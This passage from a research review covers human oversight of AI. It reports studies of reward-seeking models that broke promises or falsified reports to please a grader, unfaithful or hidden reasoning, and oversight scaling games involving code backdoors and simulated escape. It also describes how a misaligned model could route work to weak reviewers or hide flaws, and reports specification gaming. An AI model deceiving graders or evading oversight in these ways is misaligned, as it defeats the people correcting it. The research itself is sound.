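A system with no long-range goal has no reason to spend months hiding its intentions. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives some support to this argument by comparing a "classic schemer", an AI whose aims require control over the world's resources, with a *reward-seeker*, which cares only about the reward for its current actions. The reward-seeker is considerably safer, partly because separate copies of it generally have no common goal. But even a ten-minute goal can motivate a lie about the current task. According to the paper, this kind of AI is more likely than the schemer, and would pose an enormous risk if it became vastly more capable than people.

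Højmark and colleagues tried to measure reward-seeking directly. This is hard because a model that does what its developers want usually behaves the same way as one that does what is rewarded by its *grader*, the automated process that scores outputs during training. To separate the two, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced the task with the promise to the supervisor.

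| Version of o3, without safety training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The later version followed the grader's supposed wishes much more closely, even though the leadership wanted the opposite in each case. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also used documents about harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average tendency to side with the grader grew during training, although the increase was unclear on some sets. Behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

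These were intermediate versions of a 2025 model, so the percentages do not describe a product that people use. The effect may also depend on how a company trains its models. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the method may work less well on that model. Either way, the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning inevitably produces reward-seeking.

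The study also leaves open whether reward-seeking models have long-range goals. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might pursue approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. Their measure can't distinguish these motives, so a system that cares only about its current score could get the same result as one that is waiting for an opportunity.

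### Role or training?

Researchers mostly attribute reward-seeking to training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the main cause is outcome-based reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader will score highly is a good strategy under almost any reward.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to ask when training should favour reward-seeking. In each training environment, a system can either learn the skill the task calls for or reason about what will earn reward. If it trains as a translator, a programmer and a travel agent, it needs three separate skills, but it can practise the same reasoning about reward in all three. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that this reasoning gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the ordinary skills do. The post describes several of its assumptions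 as unrealistic, including that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, turns such arguments into quantities that researchers can measure during training. The framework separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

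A trait can spread even when nothing rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated training with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality, yet a separate trait became more common if it tended to accompany good actions and rarer if it tended to accompany bad ones. Similarly, if confident answers are more often correct during training, a model may become more confident in general, including when it is wrong.

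The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of outputs that show the behaviour, and Ā is how much better than average those outputs score. The constant κη depends on the training recipe, and Δθ is the increase in the behaviour's weight (on a logarithmic scale) after one batch of training. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's replies flatter the user and that these replies score 0.5 above average. The weight of flattery then increases by 0.05κη in the next batch. If only 1% of the replies were flattering, the increase would be a tenth as large. The report found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict its later behaviour, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically during training.

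The formula has no term for the job a system will eventually do, but developers who want a collaborator can still affect two of its terms. They can lower π by choosing examples that make flattery rare to begin with, and lower Ā by changing the scoring so that flattery doesn't raise the score. If they let users do the scoring, they will probably raise Ā for flattery. A team that adapts another company's finished model has missed the stage at which most of this happened. Højmark and colleagues suggest that one model might aim to satisfy the user in ordinary chat but reason about graders when a task resembles those it trained on. A collaborator built on such a model could have both habits.

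OpenAI has evidence that better training can reduce deception and related problems. As a small part of a model's broader training, it rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and transparency. The model improved on dozens of tests of deception, cheating and other problems that were not used in the training, even when the training examples for these traits came from a single domain. People want these traits in a colleague, so the method could help developers train better collaborators, but it could also help developers of autonomous agents.

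Reward-seeking makes such results harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may score well on alignment tests because it has learned what the tests reward. They also show that models sometimes recognise a conflict between user and grader as a test, and choose the user for that reason. The experiment with invented documents was designed to avoid this problem. Repeating it on a model that had received OpenAI's additional training would be informative.

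### Explanations that satisfy and explanations that are true

A duty to explain would make deception harder if explanations revealed how the system reached its answer, but an explanation can satisfy a user without revealing this. Højmark and colleagues mention a program for detecting pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, rather than signs of the disease. Suppose such a program also wrote explanations, and told a radiologist that it had flagged a scan because of a cloudy area in the left lung. The area might really be there, and she might consider it a good reason. The explanation would still be *unfaithful*, meaning that it misdescribes how the program reached its answer, if the program would have flagged any scan from that hospital.

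A researcher could test this by removing the cloudy area from the image and checking whether the answer changed. The radiologist's opinion of the explanation wouldn't reveal the problem, because she would be judging whether the reason was medically sound.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but it can be an incomplete record of the computation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Steinhardt's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026)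 says a future oversight system should be able to tell whether a chain of reasoning produced the answer or merely rationalises it.

Written reasoning can also become unreadable. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied the apparently nonsensical language that models increasingly use when they reason. In Koller's experiments, this language appeared when reinforcement learning taught a model to solve new kinds of problems, rather than bringing out abilities it already had. Koller also proved that developers can't limit this drift in language without limiting the expected reward the model can reach.

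If that is right, frontier developers have to choose between readable reasoning and performance, and their choice could depend on their aims. A company that wants an automated researcher has a strong incentive to accept strange reasoning that gets results, while a group that wants a colleague for human scientists has more reason to give up some performance to keep its reasoning readable. Readable reasoning can still be unfaithful, so that group would also need tests like the one with the altered X-ray.

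The 2020 agenda lists five research questions about explanation. The one closest to faithfulness is how people and machines can build shared representations that cover the "internal problem-solving process". Another, about which types of explanation make decisions more transparent and understandable, could concern either faithfulness or the user's satisfaction. Two more are about users' trust and their individual needs. The remaining question is how to evaluate an explanation's quality, but the agenda doesn't specify whether quality includes describing the computation accurately.

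None of the five explicitly requires an explanation to be faithful, although Akata and colleagues criticised earlier studies for neglecting faithfulness. Their emphasis on the user is understandable, because a faithful list of a billion calculations would be useless to a user. They describe explanation as a social act that depends on what the explainer thinks the listener believes. A good teacher uses this knowledge of a student's beliefs to find the misunderstanding holding the student back, but a system rewarded in training for winning approval could use it to find the reason each user is least likely to question.

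## Can people in the loop oversee AI that is better than they are?

A radiologist who accepts an AI's plausible but false explanation is still in the loop, but she no longer protects her patients. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Khadar, Cecil and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI CHAOS!*, a workshop proposal, that well-defined methods for it are lacking. They warn that badly designed oversight can create a dangerous illusion of safety and obscure who is accountable.

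A clerk who approves every decision an AI system makes about housing benefit gives applicants no protection. If most of the decisions are right, sending some back at random would mainly delay correct ones. She helps applicants only if she can tell which decisions are wrong and has the time and authority to stop them. Meaningful human control requires both ability and authority, and an organisation can give her the authority but not the ability to recognise wrong decisions.

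Early experiments on people's ability to oversee AI were encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used tasks that specialists could do but that unaided participants and the models of the time could not. Participants who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model did alone and than they did without it. Three linked studies, all with Rishub Jain as a lead author, have since tested people as overseers alongside models more accurate than they are.

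### Evidence or a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked people whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes what it finds, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran the checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the checker's confidence.

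The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it got 60.5% right and people got 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people produced about 30 more correct verdicts, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold because it was among the best for these same sentences, so a threshold fixed in advance might raise accuracy a little less.

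They then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the checker's output for the hard sentences. When the checker's verdict was right, raters who saw only search results and selected quotes scored 79.3%, against 71.3% for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, they did about as well as unassisted raters (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. This is *over-reliance*, accepting an AI's wrong answer when one's own judgement would have been right. Showing raters a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Another group read two versions of the output that argued for opposite verdicts, and did no better or worse than unassisted raters, perhaps because they ignored both.

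Suppose the checker wrongly approves a sentence that dates a bridge to 1932, even though one of its quotes comes from a newspaper report of the bridge's opening in 1934. A rater who sees only the quotes has to compare the dates herself and may notice the error, but she has less reason to check if she first reads "accurate" and a fluent paragraph of reasoning.

When raters with evidence judged the hard sentences by majority vote, accuracy on the whole set rose to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of this gain, because these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, individual raters without help got 82.7% of the whole set right, up from 75.1%, and combining their votes with the checker's gave 90.3%. By then the quotes no longer helped, and showing the checker's full output made raters less accurate. A company that tests an assistant on new reviewers would therefore need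 to test it again once those reviewers have experience.

### Harder tasks, smaller gains

Fact-checking suits human overseers because they can look things up. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including science exams, long texts and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be behaving suspiciously. They set aside one source on which GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, was nearly perfect. On the 952 remaining test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time.

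The best way of combining people's answers with the model's reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The study was far too small to show that this gain was real. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even always choosing the better answer could not have gained much more than 8.9 points.

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came on questions the model had answered correctly, and the improvement on those it had answered incorrectly was not statistically significant.

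In *subtask delegation*, the model splits a question into parts, answers the parts it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on factual questions, though each figure comes from few questions. It lowered accuracy by more than 40 points on graduate-level science questions and did not improve it on any of the three sets of deception tasks. In those tasks, the model split up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, so none of the parts concerned whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

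GPT-5-mini had no reason to hide anything, but a misaligned model could exploit the step of dividing up the task, because whoever does this decides what the other party looks at. A person who designs the division in advance could at least make sure that the question about suspicious behaviour stays in.

People can still help with oversight. On one set of deception tasks, they did slightly better than the model, scoring 83.3% to its 81.7%. They were good at spotting manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at detecting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

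### The most a person can add

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much people could improve an AI's judgements and how much of that improvement current methods achieve. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items involve judging whether a household robot should refuse a task, and others involve judging whether an assistant's last message is deceptive. They recruited 416 raters online and used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer to each item.

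They define two quantities:

- Opportunity: Ω = Pr(person right, AI wrong)
- Risk: R = Pr(person wrong, AI right)

A *router* is a rule that decides, for each item, whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. An ideal router would pick a right answer whenever either had one, so its accuracy would be the AI's accuracy plus Ω. Its gain over the better of the two would be min(Ω, R), the smaller of the two shares. If Ω is zero, the person is never right when the AI is wrong, so using the AI's answers throughout would be just as accurate. The same is true of using the person's answers if R is zero.

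Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of items and people were right on 62.5%. Out of every 1,000 items, the results were:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Person right** | 498 | 127 (Ω = 12.7%) |
| **Person wrong** | 155 (R = 15.5%) | 220 |

An ideal router would therefore reach 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. This gain of min(12.7, 15.5) = 12.7 points is far more than anyone gained in the two earlier studies.

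If people and AI made unrelated mistakes, people would be right on 62.5% of the 34.7% of items that Sonnet gets wrong, and the opportunity Ω would be 21.7%. The actual Ω is nine points lower because people and Sonnet tend to fail on the same items.

The errors of two AI models overlap even more. On the test items, an ideal router choosing between Sonnet and a Gemini model would reach 74.9%, while one choosing between people and either model would reach 78% or 79%. This is good evidence for keeping human overseers, since people were less accurate than either model on those items but still made the more useful partner. People were especially useful on clearly described household tasks, where they refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted.

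The size of the opportunity depends on the choice of tasks. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect AI leaves people little to correct. For example, they excluded a test of finding backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%, which limited Ω to at most 4.2%.

### Help that spreads the AI's mistakes

One way to use this opportunity might be to give people AI help. In one condition, Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. They tried to avoid over-reliance by randomizing the order of the answers and hiding the model's confidence.

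Human accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with help and 62.5% without. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the opportunity shrank:

- Without help: Ω = 34.7% × 36.7% = 12.7%
- With help: Ω = 34.7% × 20.6% = 7.1%

The ideal router's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.4%. Because human accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right, overall accuracy changed by less than one point, even though almost half of the useful corrections disappeared.

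A version of subtask delegation that used Gemini had a similar effect. It raised overall human accuracy to 64.5% but cut accuracy on Gemini's errors from 36.2% to 21.8%. An employer who adopted it because reviewers' overall accuracy had improved would have made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

Shi and colleagues describe an item with two nearly identical replies to a question about music and hormones. One reply ended by asking about a film the user had watched. The user preferred that reply, and so did all three raters who had no help. Sonnet wrote in its explanation that the film question seemed out of place, and all three raters who read the explanation chose the other reply. The raters had not seen the earlier conversation, so they could not know whether it had mentioned the film.

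Listing a right answer beside a wrong one did not help much either. On the lie-detection items, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the right one.

For these comparisons, Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate studies and could not establish that raters had been assigned at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the effect. The raters were also not experts. The radiologists in the knee study described earlier made the opposite mistake, keeping their own wrong answers when the AI was right. A hospital would need to know which mistake its staff make before trying to correct it.

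### Why confidence does not find the errors

A real router has to choose between the AI and a person without access to the right answer. Like the radiologist who may overrule the AI, it gets one more item right than the AI alone each time it picks a person who corrects the AI, and one fewer each time it picks a person who is wrong when the AI is right.

In the table above, the person and the AI disagree on 282 items where just one of them is right, and the AI is right on 155 of these. Choosing between their answers by coin toss would give about 14 fewer correct answers than always taking the AI's.

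Most routers use the AI's answer when its confidence is high and the person's answer when it is low. This worked for the fact-checker, whose confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well. But in the study by Xu and colleagues, confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers on the deception tasks.

Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's stated confidence was more informative. A randomly chosen right answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. But routing also requires finding questions on which the person does better, and many questions that are hard for an AI are hard for people too.

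Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points worse than relying throughout on whichever was better overall, the person or the AI. Some combinations helped. Across all test items, the best rule for Sonnet and unassisted people gained about one point out of a possible twelve.

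The routers did worst on the datasets about safety and deception, where oversight matters most. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people had judged correctly, so a router that relied on consistency kept Sonnet's answer. A second type of router, which used the content of the question instead of confidence, missed many of the same cases. Both types missed about 59% of the available human corrections on the safety and deception datasets, but only 3% or 4% on the others.

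Better measures of confidence might help with honest mistakes. They would help less if the AI doing the checking were misaligned, because it could give an answer it was certain was false. An organisation would then need a reason other than the AI's uncertainty to send a case to a person.

### A widening gap

The three studies do not show how oversight changes as AI pulls further ahead of its overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, investigated this with AI models on both sides. One model, the Guard, tries to catch or stop another, the Houdini. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the Guard's score in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

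p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard 400 points behind in that game wins about 9% of the time.

A model that leads in general ability does not always lead by the same amount in a particular game. Engels and colleagues therefore measured how fast each side improved at four games as models became more capable overall. In debate, where a judge decides which of two models is arguing for the truth, better models made better judges but not more successful debaters. In a game about hiding backdoors in code, better models improved more as attackers than as inspectors, mainly because they wrote more working backdoors rather than better-hidden ones.

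They used these trends to estimate how often *nested oversight* would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every step has to work, so three steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. The table gives the estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

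| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the result for debate is less impressive than it looks. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

These numbers do not predict how often people will lose control of AI, because a prompt told the models to deceive, and describing an escape in a game is much easier than carrying one out. The comparison between games is more useful because it suggests choosing forms of oversight in which being more capable gives an AI little advantage. This matters especially for human overseers, who do not become more capable each time a company releases a new model.

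The fact-checking study offers a possible example. Its software guaranteed that each quote appeared on the web page the checker cited. A more capable model could write more persuasive reasoning, but it could not alter the quotes. The protection is partial, because the model could still choose misleading quotes.

### More code than anyone can read

Overseers can be able to judge an AI's work but lack the time to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another developer normally reviews before it goes in.

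By April 2026, the company's developers were proposing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, and about 90% of these carried a label attributing them to AI. The number of people reviewing changes had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to deal with. The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers:

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
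| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed careful reading.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps many of the old reviews were unnecessary. However, developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem, so a flaw that an AI had deliberately hidden would not affect this figure until someone found it.

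This is one company with generous AI budgets, and others may protect their reviewers' time better. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go in without human review, so that the choice doesn't depend on how many reviewers have time to spare.

### When should a machine trust a person?

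Researchers in the hybrid intelligence programme often approach oversight through *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches how reliable the other party is. Most work on the subject concerns people's trust in machines. In a doctoral thesis at TU Delft, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) instead asks how a machine should judge a person's trustworthiness. A router has to make the same judgement whenever it decides whether to use a person's answer.

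The routers described above mostly used confidence scores and agreement between raters. Centeio Jorge argues that what makes a person trustworthy depends on the task, and that the person must be willing to do it as well as able. In the thesis's studies, weighing benefits such as rewards against drawbacks such as time and effort often explained which tasks people chose. A router that considered only competence could therefore send a senior developer her fortieth AI-written change of the week when she is able to find the flaw in it but doesn't want to look.

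Centeio Jorge suggests asking people about their competence and willingness. In one study, participants wanted machines to consider their willingness only when the situation was not critical. In urgent or high-stakes work, they cared most about efficiency. That preference is awkward for oversight, because an unwilling overseer can do the most harm when the stakes are high.

Centeio Jorge also warns that machines that can distrust people could harm them or undermine their autonomy. If the supervised AI itself judged how far to trust its reviewers, it could also evade oversight by sending the work most likely to be rejected to reviewers who were tired or easily persuaded. A company that used artificial trust for oversight should therefore run it on a separate system.

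### Slowing the user down

Another remedy is to make an AI's answer slightly harder to accept. At a workshop at the HHAI conference, Natali, Frischmann and Cabitza (2024) promoted "frictional protocols", design choices that slow an interaction down so that people think more. *Chiara, Giacomo and Tommaso at HHAI 2026* (2026), a research group's news item, reports a third workshop on the subject in Brussels, which included a proposal for frictional interfaces to language models used in science.

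Friction can be as simple as an extra click or a disclaimer, two of the measures that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists. A *cognitive forcing function* is more demanding because it makes the user think before she can accept the advice, for instance by requiring a doctor to record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's.

The hospital can do this and still follow the earlier, seemingly conflicting advice that, to avoid flattery, the AI should commit to a reading before it learns what the radiologist thinks. The radiologist and the system each record a reading separately, and the software then shows the two side by side.

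*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that well-explained delays help people tell correct advice from incorrect and reduce over-reliance. It also describes an inverted U, in which too little friction lets users skim and too much burdens them needlessly. Natali's doctoral thesis, *Frictional AI* (2026), reports radiology evaluations in which structured friction reduced inappropriate reliance without an unacceptable loss of performance. The practitioners felt that it suited the way they make diagnoses. How much loss is acceptable is partly for patients to decide, and they might accept less than researchers do.

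It is less clear whether friction works by making people think or just by making them wait. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compares two versions of a writing assistant, one that becomes available once the user has engaged with the task herself and one that becomes available after a similar delay whatever she does. In Shi and colleagues' data, raters in some conditions took much longer without consistently becoming more accurate, which suggests that time alone is not enough.

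Most existing forms of friction are tied to a particular task. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) explores friction that designers could add to individual turns of any chatbot conversation. Such friction would be easier to use in general assistants, whose designers can't predict which questions people will ask.

### What each field could test for the other

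Researchers studying friction could measure how often people using their interfaces are right when the AI is wrong, and report Ω and R alongside overall accuracy. A delay that made people more sceptical of everything would reduce over-reliance but also make them reject more correct answers.

Sonnet's help raised human accuracy by 7.3 points on items Sonnet got right and lowered it by 16.1 points on items it got wrong. If adding friction to the interface could prevent the loss and keep the gain, people would be right on 67.3% of items without a router. That would be two points better than Sonnet alone.

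Shi and colleagues already suggest asking people for a judgement before showing them advice, a standard technique in friction research. They want researchers to test it on confident but wrong answers, which routers tend to miss. Their datasets of safety tasks would give friction researchers a harder test of the technique than another study of everyday advice.

Friction would be hard for the software company to add, because its reviewers are already short of time. Slowing them down on every change would lengthen the queue, and slowing them down only where the AI's confidence was low would miss the mistakes it made with high confidence. The company could instead require a careful, independent review of a random sample of changes. It could also plant known flaws in some of them and count how many the reviewers caught, to estimate directly how well they catch the AI's errors.

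Researchers studying friction could also borrow from Engels and colleagues by giving the same people the same interface with a series of increasingly capable models, correcting for practice, and plotting how many of each model's errors those people catch. The three linked studies tested people against models from a narrow range of ability, so they cannot show how steeply that number falls as models improve, or whether evidence or friction would slow the decline.

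## Do goals drift less when a system keeps adapting to people?

Catching an AI's mistake is more useful if the system doesn't repeat it. Researchers in the hybrid intelligence programme hope that a system that keeps learning from people will stay close to what they want. But many small adjustments could instead move the system away from what they asked for.

The family in the first section asked their meal-planning assistant for little salt, but its plans became saltier over two months as they praised the tastier dishes. The assistant may have lost track of the instruction as the conversation grew. Its developers may have trained it further on the family's praise, so that it now favours salt. Or it may have changed the family's tastes, so that they no longer want low-salt food. Repeating the instruction in a new conversation would help to distinguish the first two explanations. An assistant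 that had only lost track would return to low-salt plans, while one with further training might not. But if the family's tastes have changed, nobody would think to run this test.

### Losing track of an instruction

In the goal-drift experiments mentioned in the first section, Arike and colleagues had models manage a simulated investment fund. In one version, they instructed the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but also gave it news articles and emails from stakeholders favouring profit. An agent that put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without this pressure and 60% with it would have a drift score of 0.2.

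When the instructions only stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.25 and 0.37. When the goals were reversed, so that the pressure was towards lower emissions, the scores rose to between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other removed most of the drift. The most effective emails appealed to the models' training to be helpful, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. A collaborator trained to be as helpful as possible may therefore be easier to talk out of its instructions.

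Firm instructions worked less well in another version of the experiment, where the agent pursued profit until the fund was large enough, and then had to notice this and return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64. Agents were generally worse at selling their old holdings than at choosing new ones.

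To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced only the agent's replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of those replies. This supports the pattern-matching explanation from the first section, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

Newer models resist pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when the same models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the experiments. Some of the drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did much better once the prompt stated that its budget included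 the stocks it already held, which it could have learned by asking the user one question.

Inherited drift matters for hybrid teams because their members routinely take over each other's unfinished work. An agent might keep to its goals through months of argument from its users and still drift from them when it reads another agent's files.

### Does correction bring the goal back?

An ideal experiment would have people correct an agent every five steps, every fifty or never, and measure how far its goal drifted. The closest existing experiments either used software to make the corrections or measured something other than drift.

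Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had small open models play customers with a goal, such as changing a flight, and reminded them of it at the fourth and seventh turns. They measured drift as the difference between each model's word predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model that stays on goal. Drift levelled off instead of growing without limit. They describe this with a simple equation, in which D is the current drift and ΔD is its average change by the next turn:

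ΔD = a + bD

If b is negative, high drift tends to fall, and D settles at −a/b. With a = 2 and b = −0.1, for example, it settles at 20. Corrections that removed an average of 0.3 per turn would lower that level to 17, but D would climb back to 20 if they stopped. Reminders had an effect of about this size on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, lowering its estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6, and drift sometimes resumed after a reminder. This evidence suggests that correction reduces drift only while it continues.

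The content of a correction seems to matter more than its timing. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations and measured how far their behaviour drifted from the role. A general reminder of the role reduced drift by 22–27%, repeating the full description reduced it by 35–38%, and an instruction about the specific behaviour that had slipped reduced it by 87%. No method eliminated drift, and there was no evidence that correcting the models when a monitor detected drift worked better than correcting them on a fixed schedule.

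This is encouraging for collaboration, because someone who eats the dinners can object to the soy sauce specifically, which is more useful than repeating "keep salt low". However, the software that wrote the specific instructions had a table comparing 18 behaviours with their targets, and few people keep such a careful record of what they originally wanted.

Frequent correction can also do harm. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) varied how often an AI supervisor intervened in a team of five agents that answered questions by searching for information. Without a supervisor, the team scored 42.5 out of 100. The table shows how the score changed with a supervisor trained for this job with reinforcement learning and with one without that training.

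| How often the supervisor intervened | Untrained supervisor | Trained supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At about a quarter of the agents' turns | −1.0 | +3.9 |
| Whenever one agent handed work to another | −7.1 | +5.3 |

The untrained supervisor did the most damage when it intervened at every handoff, and the agents then needed 24.1 turns per question instead of 9.2. A person who can't tell good work from bad might have a similar effect, so advising people to check in more often makes sense only if their corrections are usually right. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, adds that help has to fit what the agent is doing.

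*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (2026) reports an experiment on "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in words and an AI writes it. People gave the instructions in 75%, 50% or 25% of the rounds, and an AI gave them in the rest. Performance in the last three rounds was 2.23 with the largest human share, 2.02 with the middle one and 1.85 with the smallest. All three mixtures did better than AI guidance alone, though for the smallest human share the difference could be due to chance. The result fits the idea that people keep a project on course, but they may simply have given better instructions in each round.

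Another approach is to let the agent decide when it needs a person. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, built an agent for the video game Minecraft that consults a human expert after repeated failures, and it completed many more of the difficult tasks. This helps an agent that is stuck, but an agent whose goals have drifted may not be stuck, so it may not ask for help. For example, an agent managing a fund may make a large profit after it has switched from cutting emissions to making money, so a person has to check on it at times it doesn't choose.

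Even a good correction can get lost. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, warns that compressing a long conversation to save space can silently erase the agent's constraints. The family might correct the assistant in March and find in June that both the correction and the original instruction are gone.

### When the system itself keeps learning

Starting a new conversation no longer helps against goal drift if the system's weights or stored preferences have changed. Akata and colleagues acknowledged that learning of this kind is in tension with safety, but considered the learning necessary for a hybrid system "to function at all". They proposed three kinds of constraint, each of which has weaknesses.

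Developers can put a constraint in the reward. Suppose the meal planner learns from the family's ratings, which rise by 3 points for every extra gram of salt. If the developers subtract 2 points per gram, the planner still gains 1 point for each gram it adds. If they subtract 5, it gains only by adding salt that the penalty doesn't count, perhaps by recommending a salty sauce to serve on the side. In their review of bidirectional alignment, Shen and colleagues call this *specification gaming*, where the system satisfies the stated objective in a way that nobody intended.

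They can also write the constraint as a symbolic rule, such as a maximum of 2 grams of salt per dinner, and have separate software reject any plan that breaks it. Praise won't change that limit. But the rule restricts only what it specifies, so the planner could move the salt to lunch. It also depends on accurate information about ingredients, and someone has to update it if the doctor's advice changes.

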